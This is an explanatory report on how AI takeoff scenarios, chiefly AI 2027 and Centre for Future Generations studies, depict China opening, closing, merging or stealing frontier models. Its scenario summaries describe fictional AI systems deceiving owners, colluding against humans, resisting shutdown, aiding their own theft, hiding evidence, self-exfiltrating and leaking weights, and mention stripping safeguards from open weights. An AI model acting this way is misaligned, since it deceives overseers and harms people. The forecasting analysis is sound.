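# How AI takeoff scenarios depict China's decisions to release, close or steal advanced models

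## Open weights, closed models and what the scenarios try to predict

An AI takeoff scenario is a story, with dates, about how AI systems go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it during a period called the takeoff. Forecasters write these stories to think through events that nobody can observe yet. In several of the detailed ones, China's government has to decide whether Chinese companies may publish their models, whether to merge their laboratories, and whether to steal a model from an American company. In AI 2027, the best known of these stories, China pools its laboratories in one secured project and steals an American model. Events so far have differed from that story on at least one point. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected since January 2025 that Beijing would force its companies to close their models,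 but that open releases had continued as of August 2026.

### Weights and who holds them

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that made it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call these models open source, usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence, notes that most developers release the weights but withhold the training code and data. A downloader can therefore run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a user who has the weights can remove this safeguard with further training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight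 AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, warn that a small number of harmful training examples is enough.

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Users reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can monitor requests, cut off a customer and change the model quickly. Some closed models have no outside users.

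Developers can distill a closed model by collecting a large number of its outputs and training their own models on them. Distillation differs from theft because the developers never obtain the stronger model's weights, although the company that built it may object to both.

A group of models' lag is the time by which it trails the best available model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

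The scenarios mostly describe what happens once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, which is called automated research. They often express its effect as a research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 3, a laboratory makes a year of ordinary progress in four months. Many writers also use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They define the threshold differently, so a claim that "AGI arrives in 2028" is hard to check without the writer's definition.

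### The companies

Six Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops Qwen, which is among the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was keeping its top products closed in the summer of 2026, according to Webster's newsletter piece *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (2026). Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, released its Hy4 model in November 2026.

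### A ladder of release decisions

The distinction between open and closed is too coarse for these companies. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from systems only the developer can use to systems whose components are all public. Her scale sorts models by what users get. To describe China's decisions, it also helps to know what the developer removed before release, how long it waited, and which country the user is in. Including these factors gives a somewhat different scale, with the most open decision at the top.

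| Decision | What a foreign user gets | A case at or near this point |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full weights | The complete file, to run and modify | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 |
| Publish the weights after reducing dangerous abilities | The file of a model that is weaker in chosen areas | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |
| Delay the weights | Limited or paid access first, the file later | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
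| Offer an API only | Answers, never the file | Alibaba's flagship Qwen, autumn 2026 |
| Allow domestic use only | Nothing | The US request to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Keep the model for internal use | Nothing, and domestic customers get nothing either | Google's Flamingo |

Moonshot took cyber-related material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised the weights by 4 November, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Z.ai waited instead. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the dates: the company presented the model on 14 August, held the weights back because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned, let its announced release date pass, and put the file online on 28 August. During those two weeks an outsider could not distinguish a delay from a decision to stay closed. Anyone who reads the news for signs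 of a Chinese turn has this problem, since a closed release looks the same on its first day whether or not the weights are coming. (A delay can also end early. Solaiman recalls that Stability AI planned to release its image model Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.)

A single company can also make different decisions for different models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model but released those of a much smaller one in early December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's written policy for such decisions. For each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, the company compares a new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the global frontier. If the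 new model is weaker than the open-weight reference, DeepSeek may publish its weights. If it matches or beats that reference, DeepSeek requires further analysis, mitigation and approval. If it is at the frontier, DeepSeek may publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. DeepSeek assesses its website and API separately, so it may still offer customers a model whose weights don't qualify for publication.

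Restricting a model to domestic use is the decision with the fewest real examples. The closest is from the United States, where the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction that later ended (Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would not go that far. They would restrict transfers abroad of weights and source code for models above certain thresholds, with streamlined licences for open-source technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). They would not cover access through APIs, websites and mobile apps (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). If applied strictly, such rules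 would push a company to offer its models only through an API, though a lenient application might let it keep publishing weights.

Solaiman notes that in the most closed case, nobody outside a select group at the developer knows that the system exists. The public record of Chinese releases therefore includes only what companies chose to show.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, because copies sit on machines it does not control. Webster's newsletter notes that a company ordered to withdraw old weights could remove them from its main download pages, but this would have no real effect. If China stops open releases, the change would therefore apply only to future models, and the weights its companies have already published would stay available to everyone.

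### Closing, centralizing and stealing

Centralization means merging laboratories, researchers or computing power under one state-directed project. Scenarios tend to present centralization, closed models and theft as parts of one national strategy, but a country can pursue any one of them without the others.

The United States is the clearest example of closing without centralizing, since its leading developers compete with one another and keep their best models closed. The same has happened on a smaller scale in China. When Alibaba first kept a top model proprietary in 2026, some observers wondered whether the state was behind it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish their models, and Webster's newsletter concluded that the episode pointed to company strategy. Laboratories could also merge into a state project that publishes its models, for prestige or to make foreign developers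 depend on them. And an intelligence service could steal weights and pass them to one private company without any merger, while every other Chinese laboratory kept publishing.

There are arguments for linking secrecy, merged laboratories and theft. A single project is easier to guard than six companies, so a state that has merged its laboratories may find it easier to keep its models secret. Theft makes sense only if the other side's models are closed and ahead, as they are at present, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes closed weights as attractive targets for this reason. But these arguments are only about how one development makes another more likely, and each development needs its own evidence. Neither a report that Alibaba has withheld a model nor a proven theft would show that Beijing is merging laboratories.

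Distillation complicates this a little because it depends on the other country's release decisions. An American company that sells API access makes distillation possible, however well it guards its weights. If the company only uses the model internally, a rival has to develop the model's abilities itself or steal the weights.

### Why release decisions weigh more near automated research

Publishing a model gives rivals a product they can use or sell. If the model can do AI research, rivals can also use it for their own research, and the publisher cannot take it back.

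Suppose laboratory A is six months of ordinary progress ahead of laboratory B, and A's newest model triples its research speed while B still works at the normal pace. If A keeps the model to itself, it gains two more months of ordinary progress on B every month, so after half a year its lead has grown from six months to eighteen. If A instead publishes the weights on the first day and B can run them just as well, both work at triple speed. A's lead then stays at six months of ordinary progress, which B can cover in two calendar months.

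The calculation leaves out computing power. Webster points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, so a rival with few chips would get far less than a multiplier of 3 from the same model, and one with more chips than the publisher might get more. The calculation also assumes that the published model is better than anything B already has. When a trailing laboratory publishes, the leader may learn little, and the other trailing laboratories benefit most. The decision is most delicate when several developers are close to automated research at the same time, since a release by any one of them could bring all the others to that point. Losing control over safeguards is also more serious then, because users who can remove them would have a far more capable system.

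The Chinese state also has a say in whether companies release weights. Webster argues that the government certainly has the means to stop them, and infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The inference seems fair if officials knew roughly what those models could do, but it gives little indication of how they would treat a model that could replace a research team.

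### What a scenario can show, and how to test one

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to happen as written, even though the events become easier to picture. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers easily mistake a good scenario for a likely one because its details are plausible, but a scenario is not a probability estimate, even when its author also publishes estimates next to it. Tabletop exercises, in which participants act as governments or companies and decide turn by turn, have the same limit, and their results depend on who takes part.

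Writing a scenario forces its author to be specific. The author must decide whether the theft comes before or after the merger, why the thief acts in that month and not a year earlier, and how the victim responds. These decisions expose weak steps in the reasoning that an essay could pass over. The author also has to commit to dates, so readers can later check the predictions against events.

The test begins by splitting the scenario into single claims, each with a date and an observable result. "By the end of 2026 most new Chinese AI chips go to one site" is specific enough to turn out false, but "China joins the race in earnest" is too vague. The next step is to separate the claims already due by December 2026 from later ones. AI 2027, for instance, places the pooling of Chinese computing power in 2026 and the theft in early 2027, so only the pooling can already be checked against the record.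 Claims not yet due can be judged only by whether events are moving in the direction the scenario requires.

Some claims depend on a condition as well as a date. One example is the claim that China will stop publishing its models once AI systems do most AI research. Two years of open releases before that point would be weak evidence against this claim, however many models were released.

Claims also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can see whether a set of weights is on a download site. A merger of laboratories is harder to follow, though changes in where researchers work and where chips go should offer some evidence. A theft may leave no public trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that finding does not rule out an undetected theft.

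## The Chinese project in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how superhuman AI might arrive, in a story that runs from mid-2025 into the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team of five authors, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's forecasts as a narrative. They published it on 3 April 2025, so all the events in the story were predictions.

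AI 2027 centres on two fictional companies. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. DeepCent is the leading Chinese developer. AI 2027 uses an invented name to avoid singling out one of DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others, all of which it considers to have strong projects. OpenBrain numbers its models Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on, and builds them mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up that research by a factor of 1.5.

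### China merges its laboratories

The Chinese storyline begins in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power. American export controls keep the best chips out, and China's own chips are about three years behind. DeepCent does impressive work under these conditions but trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months.

In AI 2027, the General Secretary of the Communist Party has favoured manufacturing and distrusted software companies. Hawks in the Party now warn him that he can't ignore the race to AGI any longer, and he begins to nationalize AI research. Nationalization takes about a year. The companies first have to share information with each other, and by the end the best researchers have joined a collective led by DeepCent, where they pool insights, data and computing power. According to the scenario's footnotes, the companies at first share only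 ideas, because they are busy finishing their current work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks between their datacentres, so that one site might train a new model while another runs experiments.

The state also founds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a very large new datacentre for DeepCent and guarded housing and offices where the researchers will eventually live and work. The collective now uses almost half of China's AI computing power, wherever the chips are, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

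Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that these shares aren't higher because much of the remaining computing power runs recommendation algorithms for internet companies or sits in small clusters too scattered to be useful. Some companies had also already secured large orders of chips and don't want to hand all of them to the national effort. The zone's share of new chips still passes 90% by the end of the year, but the zone has far more electricity than chips and will need at least another year to get enough chips to use it all.

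### The theft and the summer of 2027

Even after the laboratories merge, China's weaker models give less help with research, so its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership has to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that OpenBrain may guard more closely.

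In AI 2027, China holds off on stealing a model until OpenBrain has a more advanced one. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress, and keeps it for internal use. In February the Chinese leadership orders the theft of Agent-2, and its agents succeed. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, and the President authorizes retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its AI development zone off from outside networks and restricted what each group inside it can see. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

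DeepCent then has to run a model designed for better hardware. It has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over a larger number of weaker chips of several types that don't work together easily. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that fixing this mostly takes effort and testing, so it is a good first job for Agent-2 itself. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies do.

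The table lists the figures that AI 2027 and its footnotes give for China's position. AI 2027 uses the Nvidia H100 chip as its unit of computing power, so a datacentre with 2 million H100 equivalents has the computing power of 2 million of those chips.

| | Mid-2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of world AI computing power | 12% | not given | 10% |
| Share of Chinese computing power in the zone | not given | 40% | 60% |
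| Size of the zone in H100 equivalents | not given | 2 million | 5 million |
| DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain | 6 months | not given | 2 months |
| DeepCent's research multiplier | not given | not given | 10 |
| OpenBrain's research multiplier | 1.5 (early 2026) | 3 (January) | 25 |

In AI 2027, DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months to two after the theft, but the lag grows when measured in research progress. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress at 1.5 times the ordinary rate, so six months of its work is worth about nine ordinary months. The rate is 10 times ordinary in June 2027 and 25 times in August, so two months of its work is worth between 20 and 50 ordinary months.

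In AI 2027, Chinese officials are close to panic when they are only two months behind. DeepCent is moving at about half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and new American export restrictions will probably widen the gap. American security officers have also just caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain, so DeepCent will have to train its own models from now on. The doves in Beijing want to try another theft, while the hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

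### What becomes of China's system

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Each ending follows from one of the committee's two options.

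In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him by arguing that the systems may be misaligned. He offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, but the Americans refuse because they are winning.

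DeepCent builds a mildly superhuman model, DeepCent-2, in early 2028. Like the American system, by now Agent-5, it is misaligned, and it recognises that Agent-5 is deceiving its owners because it would do the same. The two systems secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own government to build weapons against the other, and in 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor will replace both systems. The successor serves the two AI systems, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. Every state disappears, including China's, and DeepCent-2 gets a share of what follows.

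In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead as a result, and DeepCent has caught up by December 2027. The American government has meanwhile merged the country's leading laboratories, which gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent has. China now considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

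DeepCent suspects that its model, DeepCent-1, has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down to check without losing ground. The Party orders it to use a quick alignment method that barely reduces performance. DeepCent has fewer alignment specialists than OpenBrain had, and it picks a method that looks good to everyone in the room but fails. In the summer of 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to the American system in exchange for resources in space. Two years later, large protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to democratic elections.

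China's AI betrays China in both endings, while America's betrays America only in the race ending. AI 2027 attributes this difference to China being behind, since a country that is behind can't stop to look for faults without falling further behind. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on the earlier assumption that China has far fewer chips. AI 2027 has no ending in which China slows down and the United States doesn't, so it can't show whether a merged Chinese project would handle a warning sign well if it had time.

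The merger may also make the failure harder to detect. When American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, Chinese officials have older models build and run tests, which find no sign of misalignment. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been running security at the datacentres where the tests took place. With all the leading laboratories in one collective, China no longer has a strong independent team that could repeat the tests elsewhere.

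### Chinese releases in the story

AI 2027 says little about model releases and never shows DeepCent deciding to stop publishing its models. In early 2026, several publicly available models match or beat Agent-0, including an open-weight one whose developer and country AI 2027 doesn't name. It could come from a Chinese company, which would be a natural guess after DeepSeek's R1, or from Meta, which was also publishing weights when the scenario was written. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland use R1 to estimate how far China lags. DeepSeek released it a month after OpenAI released o1, but the two authors think the real gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a similar model for some months before that.

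Later passages imply that DeepCent's best models are closed. The zone is cut off from outside networks by February 2027, and DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 to speed up its research. The clearest evidence is in the slowdown ending. In June 2028, American diplomats say they could prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China gave them access to its weights, which they would have no reason to request if the weights were public. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse.

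*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a research supplement published with AI 2027, argues that China has no incentive to "break from open source" until its algorithms reach the frontier and it starts to worry about helping the United States. Until then, Chinese companies gain more than they lose by sharing with each other. In the scenario, China reaches that point only by stealing Agent-2. Dean therefore expects it to keep few algorithmic secrets until early 2027, and then to isolate and monitor its researchers strictly by the middle of the year.

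His argument is about research methods more than weights, but it largely applies to weights too. It is also consistent with his forecast that China starts guarding its datacentres in mid-2026. That early security is meant to stop American sabotage, and a laboratory can protect its machines from sabotage while publishing the models it trains on them.

AI 2027 has China merge its laboratories first, then steal an advanced model, and only later stop releasing its own. An open release by a Chinese company in late 2026 is therefore consistent with the scenario, even if the merger had already begun. Stronger evidence against Dean's argument would be a Chinese laboratory that reached the frontier and kept publishing its best model. It would also count against the argument if Beijing closed its models while they were still well behind, because Dean sees no reason for China to do so.

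### How the authors wrote it

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They wrote the race ending first and found it the most plausible. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. It was harder to write because they were aiming for a particular result. They recommend neither ending.

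AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. These would have helped identify steps that seemed implausible to informed readers, but they are weaker evidence about what the Chinese leadership would do. We can't tell from the number of exercises how often the players in charge of China merged the laboratories.

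Kokotajlo has some record as a forecaster. In a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and several technical developments. The controls are more relevant here because they were a government decision. But this is one prediction, about the American government, and AI 2027 itself says that the 2021 scenario "got many things wrong".

AI 2027 describes its forecast for 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The merger falls in 2026, but it happens because China's leader changes his mind about software companies, which is a guess and doesn't follow from those trends. The trends do support the conditions that might change his mind, such as China's large chip deficit and six-month lag.

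### Where the computing figures come from

The scenario has a separate supplement on computing power, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give the main Chinese figures in their notes. They estimate that China has 3 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year before. The increase has three sources:

| Source | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 |
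| Huawei 910Cs made in China | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Weaker chips imported legally | about 1 million | 250,000 |

If 3 million is 12% of the world total, the total is about 25 million. The smuggling figure must be the hardest to estimate, but a large mistake in it would not change China's share much. If smugglers had brought in half as many chips, it would be about 11%. If Huawei had made half as many, it would be a little over 10%.

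A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, objects that the supplement almost completely ignores China in its section on chip production. It points to CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links many chips so that they work together, and argues that such systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years if cost were no object and everything worked. The footnotes answer part of this objection, since they attribute more than half of China's new computing power to Huawei chips. They don't address the worry that Chinese production could grow faster than forecast, which would matter most for the later parts of the story.

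*Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project Europe 2031, reports that the AI 2027 team estimated China's share of the world's AI computing power in 2026 at 11% and the United States' share at 87%. Europe 2031 finds the Chinese figure plausible because the research group Epoch AI estimates 11.5%, measured by power consumption. Europe 2031 borrows heavily from the AI 2027 supplement, so its agreement adds little support, but Epoch's estimate comes from a separate database of chip ownership.

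AI 2027's figures for the zone are not fully consistent. If 2 million H100 equivalents are 40% of the Chinese total in February 2027, the total is 5 million, which is 2 million more than in mid-2026. The zone would need all of those new chips, or some older ones, but according to the text it gets only 80 to 90% of the new ones. For August 2027, the main text has almost all of China's computing power working for DeepCent, while the footnotes put 60% in the zone and another 15% at DeepCent's other sites, for a total of 75%. The short summary gives the zone alone 10% of the world's computing power, but the detailed figures imply about 6%. These discrepancies don't change the plot, but the full text is the better source of numbers for testing the scenario.

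China's shortage of chips is also its reason to merge its AI companies into one project. By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power and China as a whole has 10%. If six Chinese companies shared that 10% equally, each would have less than a tenth of what OpenBrain has. If all of it went to one project, the project would have half. AI 2027 calls centralization China's only advantage at this stage. But a merger doesn't produce any chips, and it takes them away from companies' other work. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much AI research gains from concentrating computing power.

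### Why the theft happens in early 2027

Dean measures security on a five-level scale he adapted from RAND, an American research organisation. A company is at level 3 if it has a 95% chance of preventing criminal syndicates and hostile insiders from stealing its best model's weights within two months. Level 4 requires the same protection against an ordinary operation by a capable state, and level 5 requires it against a state's top-priority operation, which RAND envisages as a team of about 1,000 people with up to $1 billion.

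He puts OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, and thinks Google may have been at level 3. Security slows companies down because it limits which employees can work with the weights, and he expects companies to accept the delay only when their models become valuable enough. In his forecast, the leading American company reaches level 3 in 2026. Reaching level 5 then takes about 12 months of top-priority government effort, which doesn't start until after the theft. OpenBrain's model in early 2027 is therefore valuable enough to steal, and its security can stop criminals but not states.

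Dean expects China's merged project to reach security level 5 in late 2027, a few months before the Americans, because the state is involved from mid-2026, most of the machines are in one place, and officials are more afraid of sabotage. He also expects the leading Chinese developer's staff to grow from about 200 to about 1,000 through 2026 as the collective brings researchers together. After that, both countries give only 100 to 300 people access to important secrets, which excludes most of the collective's researchers.

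The forecast is better evidence that a theft is possible than that it would succeed. A company that falls short of level 4 has less than a 95% chance of stopping a state, so the state's chance of success is above 5%, but it could be 10% or 90%. Dean also cites anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. But that deadline is almost three years after the theft in the story, and people who attend workshops on AI security may take the danger more seriously than their colleagues. The date of the theft also depends on the Chinese leadership's decision to wait for Agent-2 when it could have tried to steal Agent-1.

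### Moving the dates

When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median date for fully automated coding another year and a half later. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

The AI 2027 team later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that real progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it then revised to "more like 75%". Events in the scenario can be redated by dividing their time from publication by the real pace. An event in the middle of June 2026, 14.4 months after publication, moves to November 2026 at 75% of the pace (19.2 months) and to February 2027 at 65% (about 22 months).

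| Event | In the story | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| China starts the merger and founds the zone | Mid-June 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Chinese companies share weights and divide tasks | End of 2026 | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| China steals Agent-2 | Mid-February 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| DeepCent is two months behind | Mid-August 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 |

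The dates in the lower rows are the least reliable. The calculation assumes that one year's pace holds for the whole story, but progress in the story speeds up sharply once AI systems do most of the research. If the real acceleration came late or was weaker, the last events could happen much later than the table shows.

There is also no good reason to expect political decisions to slow down by the same factor as progress on benchmarks. The General Secretary acts because advisers convince him that China is losing a race. A new American export rule or a serious cyberattack could convince him earlier, even if the models were improving slowly. He could also prefer to keep several companies competing, even if the models improved exactly on schedule. Five-year plans, budgets and Party congresses follow the calendar, and a datacentre takes about as long to build whether algorithms are advancing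 quickly or slowly.

The theft depends more on technical progress, because the Chinese leadership is saving its one attempt for a model as useful as Agent-2. If such a model arrived a year late, a theft in February 2027 would make little sense. OpenBrain might also have an extra year to improve its security, which would make the theft harder. But Dean ties security spending to the value of the models, so on his account the improvements would also arrive late, and China would have about as long to steal the model.

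The adjusted dates are most useful for judging when the scenario's claims can fairly count as wrong. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the merger of China's laboratories is about a month overdue in early December 2026, but at 65% it isn't due until February 2027. The lack of a merger by early December would therefore be only weak evidence that China won't merge them. The theft and the secrecy that follows it are not due before September 2027 at either pace.

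## Other scenarios and role-play exercises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before AI 2027 appeared. He argued that American laboratories guarded their models and methods too weakly to keep China from stealing them. He also expected the American government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In AI 2027, China has a state project that starts more than a year before the American laboratories merge.

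Several later scenarios reuse these ideas but differ a good deal about China. In one, China overtakes the United States by making more chips and robots. In another, a Chinese company still publishes model weights after AI systems have taken over most AI research.

### Two more stories with a theft

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the main companies and dates of AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the same organisation, the AI Futures Project. The main changes are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The author kept the dates the same to make the effects of these changes easier to see, so the dates aren't a second forecast.

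In early 2027 DeepCent is more than six months behind. China has spies in each of the leading American companies, so the Communist Party knows what Agent-2 can do and orders its hackers to steal the weights. They succeed, and DeepCent fine-tunes the stolen model into its own model, Deep-1. China's laboratories don't merge in this version. DeepCent intends to release Deep-1, but it isn't clear whether outsiders would get the weights or only access to the model.

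In October 2027 China steals Agent-4 as well, this time with the model's help. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work and expects its developers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and hides the evidence. At DeepCent it secretly allies with Deep-1. By early November China is ahead for the first time, and American officials don't know why.

DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 after American tests cast doubt on the model. By then Agent-4 has copied itself to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers, and on 5 November it posts its own weights on public download sites. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. No company or government chose this release, which was possible only because China had stolen the model. A theft can therefore lead to publication even if both the owner and the thief want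 secrecy.

Shortly before the leak, the American president responds to China's lead by forcing OpenBrain to hand most of its computing power to a competitor, so in this story only the United States centralizes. The leading AI systems eventually agree to divide the universe. The Chinese system gets half of space, and the Communist Party loses power.

*The future of AI*, a study by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes another theft. The study has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds up sharply and whether a single actor comes to dominate.

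In the second half of 2026 in CFG's "Arms race" scenario, the leading US company shows officials a model that finds unknown security holes in widely used software. The US president starts a secret project with the three top American laboratories, and China soon finds out. On their president's orders, Chinese AI companies form a consortium with the government, pool their computing power and stop publishing weights. They plan to move their researchers to a new zone near the Three Gorges Dam.

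In one scenario, China's Ministry of State Security decides to steal American weights but waits for better models because it expects only one chance. In 2027 it takes the weights of several recent systems, with help from an employee who has been at the company for two years. By June China has caught up, although it has trouble running the stolen models on its own hardware. It also fears that the Americans have poisoned them, so it uses them to train new models and keeps them out of its military systems. Within a year it is somewhat behind again, because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks the American teams' practical knowledge.

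In July 2028 China proposes a pause in military AI development and links it to Taiwan. The United States refuses because it could not verify the pause. In one ending China invades Taiwan, and in the other a blockade leads to a nuclear standoff and an uneasy truce.

Much of this resembles AI 2027, including the guarded zone beside a power station and the decision to save the single attempt. In AI 2027, however, China's leader orders the merger because his country is falling behind, while in CFG he does so in response to a secret American project. According to CFG, a Chinese merger would be much less likely if Washington left American companies separate.

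The scenarios also give different reasons for closing. Dean's security supplement to AI 2027 has China keep few algorithmic secrets until it reaches the frontier. In CFG's story, the companies stop publishing as soon as they merge, months before the theft lets them catch up. CFG doesn't argue separately for this step, although a merged project could still publish its models.

### A scenario in which China keeps publishing

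Of CFG's five scenarios, "Take-off" has the fastest progress and the most open Chinese company, UnboundAI, which publishes its models. By mid-2026 UnboundAI trails only the top three American laboratories, making up for a shortage of chips with efficient algorithms. But it becomes more secretive about its data and infrastructure, and its chief executive begins to advise the Chinese leadership.

The state helps UnboundAI without taking it over. China's president arranges an alliance between UnboundAI and a large technology company with plenty of chips, which gives UnboundAI five times as much computing power. CFG assumes that both governments would rather support a national champion than build a slow state-run project. The alliance is a mild form of centralization, since it concentrates computing power while other Chinese developers continue to exist.

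By 2027, AI agents have tripled the pace of research at both UnboundAI and FrontierAI, the American leader. American officials worry that the world will come to depend on Chinese open models, so FrontierAI publishes an open model before the end of the year that is five months out of date. Two days later, UnboundAI publishes its own suite of models, which are better at software engineering but weaker at general reasoning and independent work.

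FrontierAI and UnboundAI have almost fully automated their research by summer 2028. In November, FrontierAI offers its best system, Pantheon, through an API. UnboundAI responds two months later with Sage, a family of three superintelligent models. It publishes the weights of the small and medium models but offers the large one only through APIs and tightly controlled business products.

UnboundAI's managers debate the release for weeks and consult European officials. They go ahead because businesses are adopting Pantheon very quickly and the managers fear that American companies will end up with too much power. This argument for release is about influence abroad, and it gets stronger as AI becomes more important, whereas governments are usually expected to close their models once they become powerful enough.

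Terrorists use a version of Sage Medium without safeguards to plan an attack with an engineered virus, and several people die before a lockdown stops the outbreak. By the end of 2029, second-tier American and Chinese companies have superintelligent models too. In one ending people live in abundance but have little control over events, and in the other the AI systems take over.

UnboundAI's policy is hard to label as open or closed. Judged by its published weights, the company was still open in 2029, but customers could reach its best model only through its servers. The scenario also omits an important decision by Beijing, whether to approve or forbid the release of Sage. A government that had backed the company with chips would probably want a say in whether foreigners received a superintelligent model.

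### Closing by law or by treaty

In two of CFG's other scenarios, China and its rivals jointly restrict open models because of misuse or loss of control. Neither scenario involves a merger.

In "Diplomacy", an American model escapes its developer's control in 2027 and steals about $140,000. In February 2029, a safety-minded American company announces that it can't make its newest model safe enough to release and asks the American and Chinese governments for a ban. The two presidents don't trust each other enough to stop development, but they agree to forbid the release of more capable models and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, a measure of total training computation.

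A ban on release is easier to check than a ban on research, because everyone can see a published model. But both countries can keep building stronger models in secret. In one ending, they eventually agree on a licensing system with inspections. In the other, both start limited pilot projects in 2031 with AI systems that can do independent research, and their armed forces treat the projects as a race.

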